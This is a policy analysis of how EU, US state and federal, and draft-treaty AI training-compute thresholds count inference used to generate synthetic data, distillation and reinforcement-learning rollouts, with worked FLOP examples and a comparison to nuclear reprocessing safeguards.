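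Because failed experiments are exempt, a developer that rejects 90 samples out of 100 counts all 100, but one that abandons the whole batch counts none. If a developer generates 100 batches, keeps text from 10 and describes the other 90 as failed experiments, its count falls by nine-tenths. The guidelines include no test for telling a failed experiment from a rejected batch.

Selecting text also takes computation. The guidelines exempt the training of a scoring model but not its use, so the general rule probably covers the scoring. A scoring model with 10 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens uses 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI points out that developers now use models to filter data, judge its quality and build practice environments, and that FLOP-based rules may capture only part of this work.

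### Answers written for customers

The Commission's example concerns samples that a developer generates to train a model. It does not cover a company that sells answers for a year and later trains on a few of them.

Suppose a service processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, as Google does, with models that average 10 billion active parameters. (Google has not published the real figure.) A month's service then takes about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company trains on one token in a thousand, there are at least three ways to count the generation:

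| Reading of the rule | FLOP counted |
|---|---|
| All the tokens, because the rest are discarded data | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Only the tokens used for training | 6.4 × 10²² |
| None, because the company generated them to serve customers | 0 |

The first reading would put the new model at six times the systemic-risk limit before its training began. It fits the Commission's reasoning poorly, because a developer has to generate the 90 samples it rejects to find the best 10, but a company doesn't have to write a recipe for one customer to obtain a proof it wrote for another. The third reading relies on the recital, which refers to activities *intended* to enhance a model. The second reading fits the general rule best, because the answers used for training did contribute to the model's capabilities.

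Under any of these readings, the company can run its service without counting anything until it trains on the text. No regulator has to judge the purpose of inference while it happens, which would be very difficult, as the discussion of data centres showed. The company does need records of which model wrote each answer. Its total can also jump when it uses an old corpus, because the computation used to generate that corpus is then added all at once.

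### The experts' case for counting less

Erben and colleagues, external experts whom the Commission's research centre consulted, took a different view. They would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs specific to the model's current state. This would include the computation for AlphaGo Zero's games against itself and for most reinforcement learning rollouts, but not for text generated by a finished model.

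They compare generating synthetic training text to assembling a dataset. A developer can store the text, use it years later and train many different models on it, so they do not count generating it as part of any one training run. They would treat a corpus written by people the same way. They also note that an auditor would struggle to tell which documents a model wrote, let alone which model wrote them.

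The other main difficulty for compute rules is working out how much computation went into a dataset. One developer may generate 10 answers and keep the best, while another generates 100 and keeps one. Both processes could produce the same final document using very different amounts of computation. UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, used 17 models, many of them closed systems whose developers had not disclosed the computation involved. A company that trained on UltraFeedback could only guess at the total.

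The Commission deals with varying rejection rates by counting every sample. That works when the developer ran the generator itself, but less well when it bought the text, because it may not know the generator's size or how many drafts the seller threw away. The developer may then be unable to estimate the compute even to within the 30% margin.

Erben and colleagues also want companies that generate data in-house to be treated the same as those that acquire it elsewhere. They regard better data as a form of efficiency, which regulators should account for by adjusting the limit. The disparity is even greater when the acquired data is human writing. Suppose two developers train identical models on equally good text, but one licenses the text from publishers and the other generates it with a strong model. The resulting models have the same capabilities, but the second has a much higher compute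 count under the Commission's rule.

Their proposal also has difficulties. In reinforcement learning, a developer updates the model after each batch of attempts. If it instead froze the model for a month, saved that month's attempts and then trained on them, the attempts would look like an ordinary reusable dataset. The computation would be nearly the same, but less of it would count toward the limit. It is not obvious how long a developer must save attempts before they become a dataset, and developers near the limit would have a reason to save them and train later. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition encourages developers to find methods that comply technically while avoiding its purpose.

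Distillation raises a similar problem. Their framework counts the teacher's computation when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities during training, but not when the student learns from text that the teacher wrote beforehand. A developer might choose to train on the text, even though it is less effective, simply because it has a lower count. Distillation is among the questions that they say still need specific guidance.

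They also acknowledge that recital 111 supports the opposite view. The Commission's position is easier to defend as an interpretation of the Act. But the comparison between licensed and generated text is a serious objection to the idea that the Act *should* count generation.

### The case for counting the teacher too

Other researchers think even the Commission counts too little computation, because much of a student model's ability comes from the computation used to train its teacher.

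*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a developer could train a teacher model using compute above the limit, keep it off the market, and release only a distilled student that falls below the limit. The paper suggests two remedies, both written before the Commission issued its guidelines. A regulator could cover every student whose teacher is over the limit, whatever the student's own total, or lower the limit for students about tenfold, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU.

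The first remedy doesn't require anyone to measure the compute used to generate the data. But a single document from a large teacher model might bring a student model under the rule, unless the law set a minimum amount of such data. The remedy also doesn't cover a student that learns from several teachers, each slightly below the limit.

The evidence for the tenfold reduction is mixed. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a small language model called Orca, trained with about a tenth of the computation of the ChatGPT model it learned from, and game-playing programs that learned about ten times faster with a trained program's help. But in the language-model experiments they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computation, only a 2.5-fold reduction. They estimate that tenfold is the upper end, so a regulator that applied it to every distilled model would overcorrect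 for many of them.

They argued that a limit of 10²⁴ would remain manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had crossed it by the end of 2024. That number has probably grown since then. A fairly small company crossed that level with Trinity Large in early 2026, according to the estimate given earlier.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the computation a developer pays for to produce the finished system, including creating data and training teacher models. Its main example is DeepSeek-V3, known for a training budget of about $6 million. V3 learned partly from DeepSeek's stronger R1 model, but the budget leaves out R1's training.

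Like the Commission, they exempt resources that anyone can obtain free of charge. They argue that records for open models and datasets are often poor, and that these resources already provide a baseline that every developer can reach. But they suggest an exception for anything the developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. This would stop a company from publishing a corpus shortly before a project just to remove it from the count, though the company could still do so by publishing earlier.

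They answer the measurement objection by analogy with financial accounts, in which companies often have to estimate what an asset is worth. A developer that buys outputs could use their price to estimate the computation that generated them, and explain the estimate in an itemised report. Casper and colleagues also recommend separate limits on computation and on cost, and exceeding either could trigger the rules. At $10 per million tokens, a trillion tokens cost $10 million, and an auditor can check the invoice without knowing anything about the model. A cost limit would also cover a developer that licensed the same amount of human writing, which requires almost no computation but costs a lot.

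This partly answers Erben and colleagues on licensed text, but counting the teacher's training creates a new distortion. A company may train a teacher once, serve millions of customers with it and use it to train fifty students. Each student's total would include all of the teacher's training computation, even if the student learned only a narrow skill. Erben and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably determine what share of that computation a student has inherited. Their objection is stronger against counting the teacher's training than against counting generation, because generation at least produces identifiable text.

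The final guidelines exempt the teacher's training, in line with the position of Erben and colleagues. Casper and colleagues had read the Commission's earlier draft as including it.

### American limits

American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, required developers to report models trained with more than that. According to Epoch AI, the order did not count the operations used to generate synthetic data.

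In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published an export rule that would have required licences to send many countries the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule counted operations used in pre-training and later training such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and curate training data. Its drafters did not say whether generating new text with a model counts as collection, and a developer would have had a good argument that it does. The department rescinded the rule in May 2025.

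California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its compute threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Rollouts probably count as part of the reinforcement learning. The law doesn't mention separate data generation, and people wouldn't ordinarily describe running a finished teacher model as part of the student's training run.

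New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these, if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The bill defined distillation broadly enough to include training on a larger model's written outputs, if the smaller model ended up with similar capabilities. This resembles the first remedy of Pistillo and Villalobos, with a minimum cost to exclude trivial cases.

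The legislature later amended the act to bring it closer to California's. The 2025 clause is still a useful example of how to cover distillation without counting tokens, but it may not reflect what developers must do under the amended law.

### What the draft treaty restricts

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as computation that updates a model's parameters, so generating a corpus with a fixed model doesn't count. But the draft would also restrict research on certain methods of building advanced models, including data generation. A laboratory could therefore keep generating text with a known method, but its research into better methods would be restricted.

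The reason for this combination is that better methods spread as ideas and can make every later training run more effective, whereas a given quantity of text helps only those who have a copy. But use can be hard to tell from research. An inspector might call the SYNTH team's randomised settings either routine quality control or an improvement in data generation, and developers make such adjustments all the time.

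The inspectors' access to training data before large runs partly makes up for the gap in the compute count, because they could object to a corpus for being too good.

Its treatment of reinforcement learning is less clear. The rollouts are part of a process that updates parameters, so the whole process could count as a training run. If the developer generated the same rollouts first and trained on them afterwards, only the second step would clearly be a training run. The Commission counts generation, which removes most of the advantage of splitting the work.

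### One project under each rule

An invented project shows how much these differences matter. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best 1 trillion. It then trains a student with 10 billion parameters on them, once. By the rules of 2 and 6 FLOP per parameter,

generation = 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

training = 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

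Generation takes 33 times as much computation as training, and together they take 2.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The next table shows where the project falls under each rule if the rule counts only training, and if it also counts generation.

| Rule | Limit (FLOP) | Does the rule count generation? | Training alone | Training and generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, inspectors' approval | 10²² | No | Above | Above |
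| EU, sign of a general-purpose model | 10²³ | No | Below | Above |
| Draft treaty, ban | 10²⁴ | No | Below | Above |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Yes, if the text is private | Below | Below |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Apparently not | Below | Below |
| Rescinded US export rule | 10²⁶ | Probably not | Below | Below |
| New York's 2025 bill, main limit | 10²⁶ | Apparently not | Below | Below |

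Counting the compute used to generate training data would change the result at two limits, and the rules that set them don't count it. The EU counts it towards its higher limit, but that limit is almost five times the project's total compute.

New York's distillation clause wouldn't cover the student either. To reach 10²⁶ operations, a teacher of this size would have to train on about 170 trillion tokens, several times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. The project also costs too little for the clause to apply. By the treaty drafters' estimate of chip speed, it would take about 580,000 chip-hours, or $1.7 million at $3 an hour, if the chips generate text as efficiently as they train models. The student's own training accounts for only about $50,000 of that.

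Researchers' views differ more than existing laws do. Suppose the same developer used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the teacher privately on 20 trillion tokens.

| Method | Teacher's training | Generation | Student's training | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | No | No | Yes | 6 × 10²² |
| European Commission, systemic risk | No | Yes | Yes | 2.06 × 10²⁴ |
| Casper and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

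The highest total is more than 230 times the lowest, and only the highest crosses the EU's systemic-risk limit. Pistillo and Villalobos would reach the same outcome without adding up any compute, because the teacher is over the limit. If the teacher were an open model from another company, Casper and colleagues would leave out its training compute, and their total would match the Commission's.

Small changes to the project can also move it across a limit. With a teacher of 10 billion active parameters, generation takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP and the whole project takes 2.6 × 10²³, well below the treaty's ban even if the ban counted everything. The developer might lose almost nothing by switching to this smaller teacher for rephrasing web pages, since DatologyAI had found little benefit from larger generators for that task. For difficult mathematics, a weaker teacher would probably produce a smaller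 share of correct solutions, so the developer would have to generate more text to keep the same number of them.

In the other direction, suppose the developer keeps the larger teacher but accepts only one token in fifty. To get a trillion tokens, it must generate 50 trillion, which takes 10²⁵ FLOP. Training the 10-billion-parameter student still takes only 6 × 10²² FLOP, but this brings the total just over the EU's systemic-risk limit. If the developer publishes the trillion tokens it kept, it can argue that the text is now publicly accessible and that only the training compute counts. The Commission has not said whether publishing the selected text also exempts the compute used to generate the 49 trillion discarded tokens.

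## Three ways a training limit could treat data-generating inference

Drafters of a training limit could deal with the generation of training text in one of three ways:

- A permitted-use rule never counts inference, whatever anyone later does with the outputs. Only computation that changes a model's parameters counts towards the limit.
- A licensing rule treats generating data for training as a production step. A developer needs a licence before it starts, or has to keep its yearly generation below a cap. Inference for any other purpose needs no licence.
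- A counting rule lets anyone run inference freely. If a developer later trains on the outputs, it adds the computation that generated them to the size of that training run.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues mostly follows the permitted-use rule, and the European Commission follows a counting rule with exemptions.

### Three test cases

The cases below all assume a model with 50 billion active parameters and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run, the threshold for the draft treaty's ban.

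A chat service generates 100 trillion tokens for its customers in a year, using 10²⁵ FLOP, and keeps the logs. The company then picks out the best trillion tokens, which took 10²³ FLOP to generate. It trains a new 10-billion-parameter model on them in a single pass, which takes 6 × 10²² FLOP.

A data centre runs the model only to write a corpus and never changes the model's parameters. The model writes 30 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer keeps the best 1 trillion. Training the same small model on those tokens again takes 6 × 10²² FLOP.

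A reinforcement-learning cluster trains a model in 1,000 rounds. In each round, the model writes 10 billion tokens of attempts at problems, a program scores the attempts, and the cluster updates the model on the most informative fifth. Generation takes 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and the updates take 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Case | Permitted-use rule | Licensing rule | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | 6 × 10²² FLOP, below the limit | No licence while it serves customers; unclear once it selects text | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, below |
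| Corpus data centre | 6 × 10²² FLOP, below | Licence needed before generation | 3.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above |
| Reinforcement-learning cluster | 6 × 10²³ FLOP, below | Licence needed, unless the law treats the whole loop as training | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above |

For the chat service, the counting rule leaves out the 99 trillion tokens that the company generated for customers and never used for training. If the rule included them, the total would be ten times the limit.

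The draft treaty would forbid the reinforcement-learning run no matter how it treated the rollouts, because Scher and colleagues set a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty can't stop people from running those models, so the post-training limit is meant to stop people from making large changes to them.

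### Leaving inference uncounted

The case for the permitted-use rule is that stored text cannot change a model without a training run, so inspectors can concentrate on that run without asking why anyone generated a particular answer. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the draft treaty, would permit inference on existing AI systems on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous.

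Hardware might eventually enforce this rule. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies whose development should start early. A data centre equipped only with such chips could generate training data for years but could not train a model on it, so inspectors would mainly have to check the chips.

The main objection is that better data reduce the size of the training run a developer needs. The draft treaty estimates that better algorithms already cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. If a stock of well-chosen text cut it by a further factor of ten, the developer could gain about two years of such progress at once. Tenfold is the upper end of the savings that Pistillo and Villalobos estimated for distillation, so a typical saving would be smaller.

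Defenders of the limit can reply that it is adjustable. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. The treaty also has an approved list of techniques for training runs above 10²² FLOP, and it counts data generation and curation among the methods used to create frontier models. Inspectors could therefore refuse a run whose data came from an unapproved method, even if they had not counted the inference that produced the data.

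But a lower limit is harder to enforce. The draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100 chips outside its monitored facilities. Such a cluster takes two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about ten weeks to reach 10²³. If good data let a developer build a dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, the project could fit on unmonitored chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how enforcement changes as thresholds fall. They expect that governments could still track new chips and control known ones, but that finding hidden facilities would become intractable. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and possibly millions, have no publicly known owner. Governments can therefore compensate for better data by lowering the limit only until it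 becomes too low to enforce, and a large stock of stored text makes them reach that point sooner.

### Licensing the generation of data

A licence applies before the text is generated. The other two rules apply only when someone trains on the text, and by then the developer may have made copies that no inspector can find. Preventing a stockpile of generated text would also lengthen the breakout time of a government that decided to break the treaty.

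A licence would also cover work outside the final training run. Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending, according to Denain and Wu (2026), who drew on evidence that emerged when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares. The rest includes synthetic data generation, experiments and unreleased models. A rule that covers only final runs therefore leaves most R&D compute spending uncounted.

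Current law does not take this approach. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. Its table describes the EU Act as silent on inference. That is accurate about what triggers duties, but the Act's preamble counts synthetic data generation toward the computation total.

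Some proposals would restrict inference for other reasons. *The Closing Window* proposes monitoring inference if someone builds a catastrophically dangerous system. Inspectors would either look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or verify that chips ran only approved models. Governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run the dangerous systems. This amounts to a conditional licence for inference, but the licence depends on what a model can do when someone runs it, so a model too weak to need approval could still write a useful training corpus.

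Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found four kinds of advance permission: approval before training, licences for developers or users, identity checks by companies that rent out computing power, and chips that need a periodic licence to keep working. None of the four is specific to data generation. Two of the proposals also restrict chips' processing speed, which would slow a chat service as much as the writing of a corpus.

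A licensing rule would be hard to enforce because it depends on a company's purpose, which inspectors can't observe while a model runs. A company would need a licence only if it already planned to train on its logs, so every company would have a reason to put off deciding, or at least to avoid writing the decision down.

Drafters could attach the licence to an act instead, as the proposed fissile material cutoff treaty does when it defines production as separation. They might require a licence to assemble a dataset containing more than, say, 100 billion tokens of model-written text. The chat service would then need a licence when it picked out its best trillion tokens, whatever it had intended earlier. But this gives up much of the rule's advantage, because the text would already exist. Inspectors could also hardly see the selection happen, since it means copying some files and not others.

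Another possibility is to license facilities that generate text for no outside customer. This would cover the corpus data centre, unless its owner set up a subsidiary to buy the text.

Regulators would also have to decide what a cap measures. A limit on tokens doesn't account for quality, while a limit on computation permits more useful text each year as small models improve. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score on a set of AI tests is falling. The median estimate was 73-fold a year, and a weighted average that left out an outlying group was 27-fold. Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware, so the computation needed has fallen more slowly. Even so, a cap set in one year could be far too generous the next.

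Licensing would probably work better within a country than between rival states. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference, and found that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. But those ratings assume a cooperative operator, and Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a capable state running its own models. Identity checks are also harder for inference than for training, because they must cover huge numbers of small automated requests instead of a few long contracts.

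### Counting outputs when a developer trains on them

A company reports generation only when it trains on the outputs, as under the European rule, so nobody has to judge the purpose of inference while a model is running. A developer also gains nothing by moving work from the training run to writing the corpus. In the test cases, this is the only rule that puts both the corpus project and the reinforcement-learning run above the limit.

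Its weakness is that computation is a poor measure of the value of text, since two developers can use very different amounts of it to produce equally good text. The computation in later stages of training also varies in value. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had further training in reasoning and generated more reasoning before answering. On a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, although the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the computation used to pre-train GPT-4o. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. A total that counts every operation equally would barely reflect this improvement.

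MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that parts of the draft treaty's FLOP counting are still ambiguous, and that researchers know much less about the effects of post-training and inference than about those of pre-training.

Any training limit uses computation as a rough proxy for capability, so this objection also applies to the permitted-use rule. The count of computation used to generate data only needs to be accurate enough to remove the advantage of splitting the work into data generation and training.

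Missing records are a more practical problem, which the rule could address by assigning a default amount of compute to any text of unknown origin. Suppose it assumed that a model with 100 billion active parameters had written the text and that the developer had kept one token in ten. Each kept token would then add 2 × 10¹² FLOP, and a trillion would add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit, which would give developers a strong reason to keep good records. But the default would also apply to ordinary web pages, since nobody can reliably tell which of them a person wrote. Exempting the web would recreate the gap that the European Commission left when it exempted public data.

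The counting rule does not restrict a stockpile of generated data until someone trains on it. This hardly matters for a company that wants to sell its model legally, because the company eventually has to report. But the rule protects no better than the permitted-use rule against a government preparing to leave the treaty.

### Inference as part of training

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the philosopher Toby Ord examines how extra inference affects compute thresholds. He distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training.

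Ord's argument that training thresholds become less effective is mainly about deployment. A model often gives better answers when it uses more computation on each one. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. A training limit wouldn't cover that extra inference, because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

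Ruiloba Portilla tested this against public results and found the effect to be real but limited. To score 70% on the science test, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, while those trained with a tenth as much computation needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which doesn't match the token counts.) Beyond a certain number of tokens, scores stopped improving, and models with more training did better at every level of inference. The analysis did not cover generating many answers and filtering them, which is how developers often make training data.

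Ord worries about inference during training for different reasons. The EU includes it in training computation, so it counts toward the EU's threshold. If a developer simply uses a strong model to write better pre-training data, Ord thinks the main effect on governance is that pre-training can start growing again, which existing thresholds are designed to handle.

The more serious possibility is a cycle called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer lets a model use much more computation on each problem, which improves its answers, and then trains a new model to give answers of that quality without the extra computation. The next round starts with this more capable model.

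AlphaGo Zero, the Go program described earlier, worked this way, playing 25,000 games in each round. It played 29 million games over 40 days, which Ord calculates as about 1,160 rounds. On the Elo scale of playing strength, the final program scored 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it still scored 3,055, the level of a professional. The computation used to generate games had largely been converted into ability stored in the parameters.

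Ord is unsure whether the cycle would work for language models. It might soon stop producing gains, need larger models at each step, or work only in subjects where a program can check the answers. In October 2025, Ord noted that no laboratory had been seen using it successfully for language models. Ten months later, Ruiloba Portilla called the evidence circumstantial. Developers are building smaller models that are cheaper to run, which would suit such a cycle, but public data don't show whether anyone has completed one.

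If the cycle works, Ord expects outsiders to know less about the most capable models. Ord reads the EU's threshold as requiring oversight only when a company places a model on the European market, so a company could go through many rounds internally before telling anyone. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, who reads the Act more broadly, as covering systems used inside a company with only narrow exceptions. Ord's remedy, which does not depend on which reading is right, is to require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

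The counting rule also has a gap when rounds are repeated. Suppose that in each round the current model writes a corpus using 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the developer trains a fresh model on it using 3 × 10²³. Each round then uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the limit of 10²⁴. After ten rounds the developer has used eight times the limit, but no single model has crossed it, because the count restarts with each new model. Casper and colleagues' proposal to include the teacher's computation would close this gap. Inspectors under the draft treaty could also stop the sequence, since each round would need their approval.

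### The reinforcement-learning cluster and the liquid-fuel reactor

The reinforcement-learning cluster resembles a molten-salt reactor with its own chemical plant. If the plant recovers plutonium and returns it to the core, the system produces, separates and uses plutonium in one circuit, just as the cluster generates data, selects from it and updates the model on it.

A permitted-use rule would be hard to apply to such a system. Inspectors at the reactor could not exempt the core and regulate only the chemical plant, because the same liquid flows through both. In the cluster, they would have to separate 10²⁴ FLOP of uncounted generation from 6 × 10²³ FLOP of counted updates, inside a program that switches between them a thousand times. The operator would have an incentive to describe ambiguous work as generation. A licensing rule would be similarly difficult to apply, because the licence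 for generating data and the approval for training would cover the same machines at the same time.

The sensible solution for both plutonium and AI-generated data is to treat production and use as one facility. The draft treaty partly does this, since its definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play." If inspectors count all the cluster's computation between the first rollout and the last update, they need to check only the total chip-hours, which is much easier than checking the purpose of each calculation.

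A developer could respond by making the rounds longer, which is also a problem for Erben and colleagues' proposal. If there were ten rounds, each a hundred times larger, each frozen model would write a trillion tokens before the next update, and the cluster would look like the corpus data centre run ten times. A counting rule would give a similar total either way, so only the other two rules would need a boundary between the two cases.

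The comparison fails when someone diverts material. Plutonium that a reactor operator removes from the salt no longer contributes to the reaction, and a large enough removal would be detectable in the reactor's behaviour or its material accounts. A cluster operator, however, can save a copy of every rollout without slowing the training. At 4 bytes a token, the cluster's 10 trillion tokens fit on two large hard drives. Treating the loop as one run settles how to count its computation, but the operator may still keep a corpus that could train other models.

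### Whether AI has a step like reprocessing

Nuclear law can allow plutonium in spent fuel because a state that wants to use it in a weapon must first separate it. Separation is expensive, hard to hide on a large scale, and unavoidable. The permitted-use rule relies on AI having a step with the same properties.

| Property | Reprocessing | Selecting outputs | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | A large chemical works with heavy shielding | Anything from a short program to many times the cost of training | A week on $500,000 of chips for 10²² FLOP, and a hundred times as much for 10²⁴ |
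| Visible | Yes, for a large plant | Hardly, because it looks like ordinary file handling | Yes for large runs, no for small ones |
| Necessary | Yes, to make a weapon from spent fuel | Often not, because raw text from a stronger model can still teach a weaker one | Yes, to change a model's parameters |

Selecting outputs for training fails the visibility criterion and often the other two. Nuclear suppliers wait for a customer to ask permission to reprocess, but if a law waited until a developer selected outputs, regulators would usually find out afterwards or not at all.

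The training run is a much closer match to reprocessing, because making use of stored text nearly always requires one. A model can make some use of the text without training, by looking up old answers while it works. The draft treaty doesn't restrict this, since its list of restricted methods excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change parameters. The comparison with reprocessing therefore supports leaving ordinary inference unrestricted in the case of projects that need a very large training run.

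That support is weaker because text can be copied. Under the Bushehr agreement, Russia can take spent fuel, and the plutonium in it, out of Iran. Nobody can take back text in the same way, because the owner may have another copy. A trillion tokens can also train any number of models, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is roughly enough for one weapon.

This difference seems to favour a licence, which applies while the stock can still be prevented from forming. But a single leaked copy defeats a licence, and a commercial service constantly sends copies to its customers. A licence would make most sense for text from a few very capable models that their owners kept secure and did not sell access to.

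A second difference is that the purpose of text can change after someone generates it. The same is true of plutonium, so the IAEA records all of it from the time it forms, whatever the operator intends. The equivalent for AI would be to log every output of a monitored model and decide later which ones count. The counting rule requires such a log. The IAEA stops tracking plutonium that has been used up, but a company can't prove that it has deleted every copy of old text, so regulators would have no sure basis for releasing it from record-keeping.

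The analogy's biggest weakness is that a stock of good training text shrinks the training run that follows, which is the step inspectors rely on seeing. This effect has no nuclear counterpart. Purer plutonium makes a better weapon, and a state may need somewhat less of it, but the reprocessing plant does not get any smaller. As the stock of data grows, a permitted-use rule that worked well in its first year could fail several years later, even if nobody had broken it.

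Regulators could measure how fast this happens. The draft treaty already provides for evaluations of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so its technical body can follow progress and adjust the limits. Each year, the same body could train a test model of fixed size on the best model-written text available. Leaving inference uncounted would remain reasonable if the model's scores barely rose from year to year. If they rose quickly, regulators would have to lower the limit or count the compute used to generate training data, preferably before the necessary training run could fit on sixteen chips.
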